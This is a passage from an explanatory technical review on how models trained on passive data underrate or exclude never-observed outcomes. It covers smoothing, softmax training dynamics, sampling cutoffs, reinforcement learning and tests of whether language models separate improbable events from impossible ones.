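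Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, explain that such hidden reasons generally can't be detected in a single dataset but sometimes can be with data from several places. If no hidden factor affects both choices and outcomes, one patient's treatment should give no extra information about another patient's outcome at the same hospital, after allowing for the known factors. The test assumes, among other things, that the causes of choices and the causes of outcomes vary independently from place to place. The test wouldn't help with the ramp, however many warehouses took part, because if drivers everywhere avoid wet ramps, nobody ever slips, and an outcome that never varies can't be linked to anything.

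A statistical model may also assume that effects add up. The log contains no slips on wet trips and no slips on crossings, so such a model would predict no slips on wet crossings. That prediction is wrong whenever the danger comes from the combination, as in the smooth-ramp model.

### How skill hides danger

The log contains so little about slipping partly because the drivers are skilled. A beginner might have crossed in the wet a few times and left a record of what happened. Khan and his co-authors note that trying every action at random can be too expensive or unethical when the stakes are high, so the actions with the worst possible results are often the ones with no data.

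Skill can also make a danger look smaller than it is. Suppose the ramp is slippery on 10 of 100 wet trips, and experienced drivers can recognise those 10 by the shine on the floor. They detour on those 10 and cross safely on the other 90. If the log records only "wet", it contains 90 wet crossings without a slip, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.3% for the chance of slipping. A robot that can't see the shine will slip on 10% of wet trips. Similarly, the drug looked good because physicians gave it mostly to patients it helped.

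Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, study this problem with a mathematical model in which a person repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards, like a row of slot machines, while an observer tries to work out the rewards by watching. They prove that the less the person explores, the less accurately the observer can estimate the rewards. A person who learns efficiently tries each poor option a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the number of tries. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) notes that the observer's estimates still approach the truth in this case, but can do so quickly only if the person deliberately explores more than is efficient.

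People who prepare training data may also remove the failures that do occur. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) reports that robots commonly learn from successful demonstrations, even though some failures are unavoidable when people collect the data by hand. Skilled demonstrators also seldom get into the situations that follow a mistake. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the training data cover the states in the demonstrations but not those that the robot's own errors lead to. A robot that drifts half a metre off the usual line up the ramp may have no example of how to get back.

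Adding examples of bad behaviour helps only with the kinds of behaviour they include. *OSIL* (2026), which presents a method for learning safe behaviour from unsafe examples, warns that an agent may not learn to avoid types of unsafe behaviour missing from those examples.

### Learning to experiment from passive data

The agent that Lampinen and colleagues trained by imitation seems to contradict much of this. Its training data covered 1,277 patterns of cause and effect among five variables, and variable D did not affect variable E in any of them, even indirectly. The agent still discovered and used a link from D to E when it had to test each variable in a new system and then raise a target variable as far as it could. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as acting on whichever variable correlated most with the target.

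The agent learned from the records how to find causes, then used its own tests to find that D affects E. This is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the records included the results of interventions and the agent then made more of its own. The agent did much worse when the researchers removed the testing phase or let it only watch the system, even on the kinds of patterns it had trained on. It also coped less well with new links when the training records were less varied, with 428 patterns, and did poorly with 195.

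The agent could also adapt its experiments. In a version with ten variables, a cue showed which five were relevant, and the agent learned to test exactly those five, even when that combination had never occurred in training.

In another task, explanations supplied information that the records of actions and rewards lacked. Objects varied in colour, shape and texture, and in one set of records the rewarded object was always unique in all three. The rewards therefore fitted three rules equally well, much as the log fits both models of the ramp. During training, the agents also had to predict a sentence that explained each reward. Agents trained with explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained with explanations about texture chose by texture. In the warehouse, a driver's note that the ramp is slick when wet could likewise supply information that the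 log lacks.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples of a text version of the task, in which only two of the three properties, such as colour and shape, ever earned a reward. Chinchilla could then run experiments and work out that the third property mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

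These were small systems in which tests were harmless. Lampinen and his co-authors leave open whether the results extend to more realistic settings, and they don't argue that passive learning is as good as active learning. A later paper, *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025), also finds that varied training data are important, in this case for a language model's ability to work out what would have happened if something had been different.

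*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) separates the benefit of choosing tests from the benefit of seeing their results. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to work out the hidden rules of three types of system. It did better when it designed its own tests than when it only read the results of tests designed this way. So a learner may learn less from passive data than from running its own experiments, even when the data contain the right experiments.

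Text can still give a learner a useful start, because it includes the results of tests people have run elsewhere. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) starts from a pretrained language model's general knowledge of causes and effects, uses it to choose experiments on a particular system, and trains the model further on the results. A robot with such a model might know that wet ramps are often slippery, even if its own log contains no wet crossings. To learn how slippery this ramp is, it would still need to run a test or get a report from someone who had.

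## How does training push unseen outcomes towards zero probability?

Most systems that learn from passive data adjust their probabilities until these match the recorded outcomes. The simplest way to do this is to count. Dagan, Lee and Pereira, in *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities*, write the probability that word w₂ follows word w₁ as

P(w₂ | w₁) = c(w₁, w₂) / c(w₁)

where c is the number of times the word or pair occurs in the training text. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning that no other choice of probabilities would make the training text more probable. Any probability reserved for an unseen pair would have to come from pairs that did occur, so every unseen pair gets exactly zero.

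One unseen word pair can give a whole sentence zero probability, because a sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (Neubig, 2017) gives an example with a training text of three sentences: "I am from Pittsburgh", "I study at a university" and "My mother is from Utah". A model that counts how often each sentence opening occurs gives zero probability to "I am from Utah" and every other sentence missing from the text. A model that predicts each word from only the one before it gives "I am from Utah" a nonzero probability, because each of its word pairs occurs in the text. But it gives "I study from Utah" zero, since "from" never follows "study". Likewise, if a robot estimates transition probabilities by counting, a 50-step route has zero probability when the log lacks one of its transitions.

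Adding more text fills these gaps slowly. Dagan and his co-authors cite IBM researchers who estimated that 14.7% of the word triples in any new text would be missing from their sample of almost 366 million words of English.

### Smoothing in early language models

Early language models avoided zeros by mixing in simpler statistics. In the version that Neubig describes first, the model combines the estimate for the pair with the overall frequency of the second word:

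P(w₂ | w₁) = (1 − α) × c(w₁, w₂)/c(w₁) + α × (share of w₂ in the text)

In the example, "from" accounts for 2 of the 17 words and full stops. With α = 0.1, the probability of "from" after "study" rises from zero to 0.1 × 2/17, or about 1.2%.

Slava Katz's 1987 back-off method takes a little probability away from the word pairs that occurred, which is called discounting, and uses Good–Turing estimates to calculate how much. It then divides this probability among the missing pairs in proportion to how common the second word is.

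Both methods remove the zeros, but neither is good at telling which unseen pairs are plausible. Suppose a speech recogniser must choose between "eat a peach" and "eat a beach", and its training text contains neither. Back-off will favour whichever noun is more common. When Dagan and colleagues tested back-off on unseen verb-object pairs, controlling for how common the words were, it was right about 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. Their own method used evidence from similar words, so that what people "devour" helped predict what they "eat". It did up to 40% better on the same test.

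### How a softmax treats outcomes it never sees

Modern neural networks avoid exact zeros without any smoothing. The network calculates a score a for each possible outcome, and a final step called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = e^a(i) / Σ e^a(j)

Every probability is above zero because e raised to any power is above zero. But each time the network trains on an outcome that occurred, the update raises that outcome's score and lowers every other outcome's.

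To see how far this can go, take a model with a single context, the foot of the dry ramp, and two outcomes, "top" and "slip". The log contains only "top". Let p be the model's current probability of a slip and h the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The standard training loss is −ln(1 − p), and one step down its slope raises the score for "top" by hp and lowers the score for "slip" by the same amount. The difference between the scores grows by 2hp, which multiplies the odds against a slip by e^(2hp). When p is small, these odds are about 1/p and e^(2hp) is about 1 + 2hp, so

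new 1/p ≈ (1/p) × (1 + 2hp) = 1/p + 2h

Each update therefore adds about 2h to 1/p, and after t updates

p ≈ 1/(2ht)

With h = 0.5, one pass through the 300 crossings lowers the model's probability of a slip to about 1/300, which happens to be close to the 1/302 from Laplace's rule of succession. A second pass lowers it to 1/600, and after ten passes it is 1/3,000. That estimate would suit a log of 3,000 crossings without a slip, but reading the same log ten times still provides evidence from only 300.

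A single slip in the log would stop the decline. Each pass would then include one large update raising the probability of a slip, and that probability would hover around 1/300 however many passes there were. The probability keeps falling only for outcomes that never appear in the log.

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Forking*, derive a similar result for a whole vocabulary. Each update on an observed word C multiplies the ratio between its probability and that of any unseen word u by

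exp[h(1 − p(C) + p(u))]

which is always greater than one. Like the ramp example, this treats each context as if it trained alone. In a real network, contexts share most of their parameters, so an update for one context can raise the probability of an outcome that has never occurred in another.

### Repeated data in a language model

Yu and colleagues tested the effect in a small eight-layer language model trained repeatedly on the same 50 million or so tokens (words or pieces of words). The model also had n-gram tables, which store a separate learned entry for each recent combination of two or three tokens. An automated research agent had added such tables while searching for a better design.

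During the first pass, the model's loss fell at about the same rate on the training text and on text held back for testing. From the second pass on, the training loss kept falling, but the gap between the two losses grew, with a jump at the start of each pass. These jumps made up only about 28% of the growth from the second pass to the sixth, and the rest built up during the passes. After 2,000 updates, or nearly six passes, the gap was 5.7 nats with the tables and 0.2 without them. Each extra nat of loss means that the model gave the correct token a probability about 2.7 times lower.

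The gap was largest for rare contexts because the training text contained so few of their possible continuations. When a pair of tokens had occurred only once in training, about 79% of the tokens that followed it in new text had never followed it in training. For more common pairs, this share and the gap both shrank, at similar rates. Blocking the tables for contexts that had occurred eight times or fewer removed about 72% of the extra gap.

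For example, "dog" followed "petting your" once in the training text and "cat" never did, although both followed it in the held-out text. With the tables, repeated training made "dog" more likely and "cat" less likely, whereas without the tables it made both more likely.

The averages show the same contrast. The typical probability of a continuation never seen after its context in training changed as follows between the end of the first pass and the end of the third.

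| Model | After one pass | After three passes |
|---|---|---|
| With n-gram tables | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 8,100 |
| Without n-gram tables | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 270 |

To find out where the damage came from, the researchers picked 2% of the three-token contexts at random and left their next tokens out of the training loss from the second pass onwards. They changed nothing else. During the second pass, the gap for these contexts grew by 0.007 nats, compared with 1.018 nats in a matching run that left nothing out. For a comparison group of other contexts, it grew by about 1 nat in both runs. On average, the damage to a context therefore came almost entirely from repeating that context's own examples, though the gaps for individual contexts still moved up or down by about 0.7 nats.

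With the tables, the model learned each context almost separately, which brought it close to the conditions of the ramp example. Without them, what the model learned from one context could help with others, but it still began to do worse on new text after the seventh pass. Earlier research that Yu and his co-authors cite found that up to about four passes over limited data are nearly as useful as fresh data.

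The size of the effect also depends on the setup. Most of the experiments used a single random seed, and the researchers chose learning rates that would produce a clear gap in a short run. When they trained a version with only the three-token table on 20 times as much text, the gap after the second pass was just 0.13 nats. Developers rarely repeat data when they first train a large model, but they often do in fine-tuning, which is later training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The gap returned after repeated passes over such data, reaching 0.92 nats after five passes over a set of programming examples and 0.68 nats after five over a set of mathematics examples. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an openly available model from 2026, includes a much larger table of the same general kind, but the researchers haven't tested it for this problem.

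### Rare sentences without repetition

Repeated data can't be the only cause, because an older experiment found that models underestimated rare sentences even when every training sentence was fresh. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, created a language whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained one model on 1.5 million English sentences, treated its output as the language, and trained other models on a million sentences of that output.

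These models gave new sentences from the language too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. After about five passes through the data, one model's estimates were almost exactly right for the sentences it had trained on but still too low for new ones. Training on 30 million fresh sentences reduced the error at first, but the improvement then levelled off.

The missing probability had gone to garbled sentences. LeBrun and colleagues created such sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing words at random, up to 30 times per sentence, and found that the model gave them too much probability. The model therefore underestimated the probability of sentences that the language could produce and overestimated the probability of sentences that it almost never would. These models were small even for 2022, and the researchers note that their artificial language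 probably has less structure than English. The size of the error may be quite different in current models.

### Exact zeros added after training

A softmax can't produce an exact zero, but the software that samples from its output can. Programs often generate text with top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a limit, sets the rest to zero and rescales those it kept. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a limit of 95% in their experiments for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Suppose a model that predicts a robot's future token by token gives "top" a probability of 96% and "slip" 4%. "Top" alone exceeds the 95% limit, so "slip" is set to zero and a thousand simulated crossings will contain no slips.

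They also used a temperature of 0.6, which makes probable tokens more probable and improbable ones less so. It turns odds of 24 to 1 against a slip into about 200 to 1, and odds of 499 to 1 into about 31,000 to 1. Cutting off improbable tokens makes sense because many of them lead to the kind of garbled text that the models in LeBrun's experiment overestimated. But the cutoff depends only on probability, so it also removes rare events.

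A softmax also divides all the probability among a fixed list of outcomes, so anything missing from the list has a probability of exactly zero. If the list for the ramp contains only "top" and "stopped", the software has to record a slip as one of these, and more training won't add a slip to the list.

A gap of this kind contributed to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car hit a woman walking a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which made her path harder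 to predict. The board gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone. The engineers' design had left out pedestrians outside crosswalks, so a larger training set would not have fixed the gap.

### Answers that reinforcement learning never samples

Developers now commonly train language models further using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model produces this data itself, so the data is no longer passive, but the model can still learn only from the answers it happens to try.

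*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes the most common version, in which each attempt in a group gets a score of

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. One success in a group of 16 then gets a score of about 3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

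The probability that every attempt in a group fails follows the same formula as the probability of a clean log. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 0.9999^16, or 99.84%, chance of containing no success. Only about one group in 625 contains a success the model can learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that training on the solutions the model does find can make its rarer solutions disappear. The softmax effect applies here too, because making one correct answer more likely takes probability from the others.

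### Does this training extend what a model can do?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Much of the debate relies on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with only one attempt, but with many attempts the original models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one valid solution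 for 24. They concluded that the training made existing solutions easier to find but added no new ones.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tracked individual questions in *The Invisible Leash* and found gains as well as losses. One trained model solved 48 questions that its original version had never solved in up to thousands of attempts, but failed on 175 that the original had solved at least once. Some of these changes must be due to chance. A model that succeeds once in 8,192 attempts on average has a 37% chance of no success in 8,192 attempts. But chance affects gains and losses alike, so it doesn't easily explain why there were more than three times as many losses as gains.

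They also point out that the softmax never made the correct answers strictly impossible. The trained model could still produce them, but too rarely for anyone to see them in a realistic number of attempts. By the rule of three, zero successes in 8,192 attempts is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.04%. The training also raised the first-attempt success rate on a difficult graph-colouring task from 12% to 96%, although the model solved every problem within 2,048 attempts both before and after training.

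By contrast, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that staged reinforcement learning raised a model's pass rate to 100% on one family of artificial tasks. It argues that earlier evidence for new abilities came from models trained on large mixtures of problems, which made it hard to tell how the models had acquired those abilities.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) suggests that both sides are right about different problems. The researchers trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The first stage of training covered arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps. Reinforcement learning never increased the number of these problems that a model could solve within 128 attempts, because the model could already solve nearly all of them. When the researchers used reinforcement learning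 on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the model could sometimes solve, the model improved on those and on problems with 15 to 20 steps. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too far beyond what the model could already do.

In another experiment, they varied how often the first stage included simple problems in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. With no such examples, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to the new setting. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 steps. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail to reach an answer with a very low starting probability, just as it would if the probability were zero, but a small number of examples can be enough to fix that.

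Other results suggest that the loss of rare solutions is avoidable. Wu and his co-authors compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on example solutions, using the same original model and dataset. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of solvable problems on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that, across 16 attempts, a trained model began its answers in an average of 3.2 different ways, compared with 15.6 for the original. Replacing a few tokens in the original model's output instead kept most of the gain in accuracy and much more of the variety. With 256 attempts per problem, this method also solved more problems than the trained model.

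The comparisons by Yue's and Wu's teams used models with at most 32 billion parameters and fixed numbers of attempts, so they don't establish a limit on what larger models can discover with longer training, better exploration or harder problems introduced at the right time.

### The trade-off with hallucination

Giving more probability to unseen outcomes can make a model state more falsehoods as fact. Kalai and colleagues, who link invented facts to facts that appear only once in training, trace this problem to calibration. A calibrated model's probabilities match the true frequencies on average. If such a model has no information about the date of a person's birthday, it has to spread its probability over the whole year. Only one of the 365 dates is correct, so a date drawn from these probabilities will nearly always be wrong.

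The usual training loss encourages this spread because it heavily penalises a model that gives the true date almost no probability. A model can avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed list of facts, but it is then not calibrated in this sense. Kalai and his co-authors therefore argue that a model should be expected to make errors after the first stage of training, but that later training can teach it to express uncertainty.

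Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that calibration isn't needed for the conflict to arise. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability that it gives to statements missing from its training data. Suppose there are at most K true statements, U unseen statements, and no way to tell which unseen statements are true. Each unseen statement then has a probability of at most K/U of being true, so

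expected probability given to false statements ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/U)

If there are a thousand true statements and a million unseen ones, false statements will get, in expectation, at least 99.9% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps giving probability to unseen statements.

This result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In the warehouse robot's case, people know enough about water and wheels to judge a slip on a wet ramp far more plausible than a drive through a wall, even though the log contains neither. Das and Srivastava also define a fact as anything that the source of the data could produce. By that definition, a true statement that nobody would ever write down counts as a hallucination.

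Das and Srivastava tried a more realistic definition with simple word-counting models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges decided whether each generated text could be a real review, and the share judged not to be closely followed the share that was new. But such models produce a lot of garbled text, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for modern language models.

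The conflict is also less severe when a system can give an outcome some probability without having to state that it happened. A planner can assign a 1 in 300 chance to a slip without reporting one, and a chatbot can say that an event is possible but that it has no record of it happening. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback can help too, because a model that learns which of its new statements were wrong can make fewer errors without going back to repeating its training data.

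## Can language models tell improbable events from impossible ones?

A language model gives some probability to every sentence, including those nobody has ever written. This is useful only if it gives more probability to sentences about events that could happen, such as slipping on a wet ramp, than to sentences about events that couldn't, such as driving through a wall.

### Comparing pairs of sentences

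Researchers often test this with minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ only in one word or in the order of their words. A sentence's probability means little by itself, because length and rare words lower it whatever the sentence is about. In a minimal pair, most of these influences cancel out. For example:

- The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer.
- The car was given a parking ticket by the brake.

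An explorer could hand out a parking ticket, however odd that would be, but a brake could not. The model is right if it gives the possible sentence the higher probability, and random guessing would be right half the time. The two sentences share their first nine words, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the model gives "explorer" or "brake" the higher probability after them.

*Event Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) tested five models released between 2018 and 2023. Each pair in its main set consisted of a plausible sentence and the same sentence with two nouns swapped. When the swap made the event impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher", the models scored the plausible sentence higher about 96% of the time on average. When the swap only made the event unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", they did so about 78% of the time.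 People rated the plausible sentence higher in 100% of the first kind of pair and 95% of the second. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters, reached only 84%.

Kauf and colleagues suggest that the models learned a linguistic rule that verbs such as "buy" need a living subject. Linguists call such requirements selectional restrictions, and text contains plenty of evidence for them. The rule excludes a laptop buying something but not a boy tutoring his nanny.

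The individual words also strongly influenced the models' probabilities. If a model gave a high probability to one version of a sentence, it usually gave a high probability to the swapped version too, even when the swap made a sensible event absurd. People's ratings did not show this pattern.

These pairs are a weak test of whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones. "The teacher bought the laptop" describes an event that is ordinary as well as possible, so a model could choose it over "The laptop bought the teacher" based only on how usual each event is.

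### When the impossible word fits the topic

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated three properties that normally go together: whether an event is possible, whether it is typical, and whether the key word is related to the rest of the sentence. Sentences from earlier psychology experiments gave them 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin pairs for each comparison. They report testing 35 models, although their results list 40. The models had between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, and all were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

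One set of English sentences began "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ended with one of five words. "Doctor" is typical and related to the topic. "Patient" is possible and related, but not typical. "Guest" is possible but neither typical nor related. "Medication" is impossible but related, and "stamp" is impossible and unrelated. The table gives the lowest and highest model scores on each kind of pair.

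| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Stamp | 95–100% |
| Doctor | Medication | 86–98% |
| Patient | Stamp | 87–99% |
| Patient | Medication | 69–79% |
| Guest | Stamp | 68–85% |
| Guest | Medication | 17–43% |

The last row shows the hardest condition, which includes the pair "explorer" and "brake". Every model scored below 50%, and the average was about 32%. With 154 pairs, a model that was guessing could score 43% through bad luck, but not 17%. Most of the models consistently gave the impossible sentence the higher probability. The 25 models trained on Mandarin scored between 22% and 50% on the equivalent pairs in that language. One of these pairs compared a student who "hung" a maths problem, which is possible, with a student who "baffled" it, which is impossible.

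In the other rows, where both words fitted the topic or neither did, every model chose the possible event in at least 68% of pairs. Possibility therefore affected the models' choices, but when it conflicted with a word's connection to the topic, the connection usually had more effect. A further analysis of the English pairs found that relatedness and typicality each affected the results after controlling for word frequency, which also had a strong effect.

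Larger models did not solve the problem. Google's two Gemma 2 models scored 17% and 18% in the hardest condition, while the two earlier Gemma models scored 40% and 41%. Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 31%. Michaelov and colleagues examined scale more systematically using Pythia, a set of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and saved copies from many points in their training. The version with 1.4 billion parameters improved from 78% to 100% on pairs like "doctor" and "stamp" between the 1,000th training step and the last, but fell from 43% to 25% in the hardest condition. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models trained on more text may come to rely more on relatedness, so the problem could get worse. Their prediction is based on fairly small models, and the differences between sizes were not consistent.

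### People and models on four kinds of event

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) got a more favourable result in *Shades of Zero* with different sentences. They wrote 70 openings, such as "baking a cake inside", and gave each one endings from four categories. They use "inconceivable" for events that make no sense in any imaginable world, as opposed to events that only break the laws of this one.

A group of 149 people sorted the events into the categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable ones. Another 50 people rated how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100.

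| Category | Baking a cake inside... | Answers that matched the category | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an airfryer | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | a sigh | 83% | 4.2 |

People also blurred these categories, calling 7% of the improbable events impossible and 12% of the impossible ones improbable. They could generally tell impossible events from inconceivable ones but rated the two as equally unlikely, so their sorting must have depended on more than likelihood.

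The researchers then measured the probabilities that five models, ranging from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion, gave to the endings. In every model, the average probability fell from each category to the next, in the order of the table. A program that estimated probabilities by counting word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text could not separate the four categories, so the neural networks had learned something beyond phrase counts. Hu and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through its training and found that the gap between improbable and impossible events appeared later than the gaps between the other neighbouring categories.

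These results are compatible with the failures Michaelov's team found, because Hu and colleagues did not deliberately pair an impossible word that fitted the topic with a possible word that didn't. In the baking example, the impossible word, "sigh", is also unrelated to the topic.

### How a model can represent a difference that its probabilities hide

A model calculates its probabilities from long lists of numbers, called internal states, which it updates layer by layer as it processes the text. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the four categories in these numbers. They gave models pairs of sentences from *Shades of Zero* and recorded the internal state h at the full stop that ended each sentence. For possible and impossible events, for example, they then calculated

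v = average of [h(possible sentence) − h(impossible sentence)]

The result is a direction in the space of internal states. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which sentence's internal state lay further along this direction. They made a separate direction for each pair of categories and tested these directions on sentences from other experiments.

In models with two billion or more parameters, this method separated the categories at least as well as sentence probabilities did. The directions were reliable on pairs of the "explorer" and "brake" type, from the source Michaelov's team used, where the probabilities were systematically wrong. They also worked on Kauf's swapped nouns, and no other method in the comparison handled both kinds of pair. Results for smaller models were mixed.

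The researchers also used the directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. They fitted a simple statistical model to people's answers, using either Gemma 2 9B's internal states or its sentence probabilities, and tested it only on events left out of the fit. Gemma 2 9B had the lowest score of any model in Michaelov's hardest condition.

| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Prediction from internal states | Prediction from probabilities |
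|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

A model can have this information and still make "brake" more probable than "explorer" because the probability of the next word combines many influences. Suppose the topic of cars makes "brake" 20 times as probable as "explorer", but the fact that a brake can't issue a ticket makes it a fifth as probable as it would otherwise be. "Brake" is then still four times as probable as "explorer", and nobody could detect the penalty for impossibility from that number alone. Possibility can have its own direction in the model's internal states, so researchers can measure it separately from relatedness.

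The two measurements are also taken at different points in the sentence. The model assigns a probability to "brake" using only the words up to "by the". Lepori and colleagues measured the internal state at the full stop, after the model had processed the whole sentence. Recognising that a complete sentence is absurd may be easier than ruling out every absurd word in advance.

A model may contain information that it doesn't use. To check, the researchers added the directions to the internal states of two small models while the models generated text. Gemma 2 2B normally completed "Someone measured the furniture using a" with endings such as "tape measure" and "ruler". When pushed towards the impossible, it produced "telescope" and "microscope". But the results were inconsistent, and Llama 3.2 3B still had people hitting a ball with a bat or a club when pushed towards the inconceivable. Lepori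 and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

### What a sentence's probability measures

The reporting bias that makes breathing so rare in print also affects all these tests of sentence probability. In factual text, an event's frequency depends on two things:

frequency in text ∝ P(event) × P(someone writes about it, if it happens)

Selective reporting can even make the rarer of two events seem more common. Suppose trucks slip on one crossing in 500, and warehouse staff write up every slip but only one safe crossing in 1,000. Over 500,000 crossings, they will describe 1,000 slips and 499 safe crossings. A model that learned these reports perfectly would assign a slip about twice the probability of a safe crossing.

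Reporting bias may explain part of the gap that Kauf's team found. It can make unusual and ordinary events look about equally common in text. Impossible events rarely appear, which makes them easier to distinguish from the rest. The bias can't explain the whole gap, though, because the models in *Shades of Zero* gave improbable events lower probabilities than probable ones.

Text also describes many events that never happen. Hu and colleagues give the example of a wizard who plucks a scale from a fire-breathing creature, where "dragon" is a very likely next word even though dragons don't exist. Figurative language has a similar effect. Researchers can tell people to take a sentence literally, but they can't do this when they measure only the probability a model assigns to it.

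A model that gives "brake" a higher probability than "explorer" might still answer "no" when asked whether brakes can issue parking tickets. Its training text probably contained neither sentence, so the model had to rank them by their resemblance to text it had seen, and text about cars mentions brakes far more often than explorers. The result does show that a low sentence probability is poor evidence that an event is impossible. A developer who used such probabilities to filter out impossible events would often discard improbable but possible events and keep impossible ones.

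### Other kinds of impossibility

In all of Michaelov's impossible sentences, a lifeless thing had a role that only a living one can fill. The team acknowledges that events can be impossible in many other ways. Driving a truck through a wall and baking a cake in a freezer, for example, don't break any rule about living subjects. Kauf and colleagues propose testing sentences such as "She gave birth to her mother" and a report of 12 heads in 10 coin tosses. A model can't reject these just by knowing what kind of noun a verb requires.

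Some of the lifeless subjects can also be read another way. A sentence that ends "by the medication" could continue "by the medication company". Michaelov's team added a full stop to rule this out. People in the original English experiment had also rated the impossible sentences much less plausible than the possible ones.

The directions that Lepori's team found seem to cover more than one kind of impossibility. The team derived them from sentences that broke physical laws or used an abstract noun where the verb needed a physical object. The directions also worked for biological impossibilities, such as a person being born with two wings, and for sentences with a lifeless subject where the verb needed a living one.

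The teams led by Kauf, Michaelov and Hu all tested models that had not been trained to follow instructions or reason step by step. Michaelov's team chose such models because it wanted to know whether knowledge of the world shapes a model's predictions, as opposed to its answers to questions. We therefore can't infer from its results how often a current chatbot would answer wrongly if asked directly whether an event was possible. Later training could teach a model to make better use of the information in its internal states, but it could also introduce new errors. Kauf and colleagues cite evidence that ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, tended to interpret an implausible sentence as describing the more plausible event, so it could misunderstand an event without calling it impossible.

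### Children who call the improbable impossible

Young children make a similar mistake. In a 2007 study by Shtulman and Carey, four- to six-year-olds mostly said that nobody could have a pet zebra, drink onion juice or grow a beard down to their toes. They knew that people can eat apples and can't walk through brick walls, so they understood the question. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026) reviews this study and many later experiments, including some in China and Iran, which found the same pattern.

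One explanation is that children search their memory for something similar and call the event impossible if they find nothing. This is close to mistaking the never-observed for the impossible. The explanation is supported by the finding that children are more willing to accept that someone could have a pet zebra after hearing about someone with a pet elephant. Adults may do the same but have more examples to draw on. Most people agree that a person could live to 120 but not to 200, and few could name a biological reason.

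Another explanation is that children try to imagine how the event could come about, and reject it if they can't. But when researchers asked six- and seven-year-olds how someone might have got a pet peacock, some suggested a pet shop, and most children still denied that such events could happen. A third proposal is that children don't fully separate what can happen from what should happen. This explains why they often deny that people can break rules, but not why they deny improbable events even more firmly than forbidden ones. Goulding and colleagues conclude that none of these accounts explains all the findings and that several processes probably work together.

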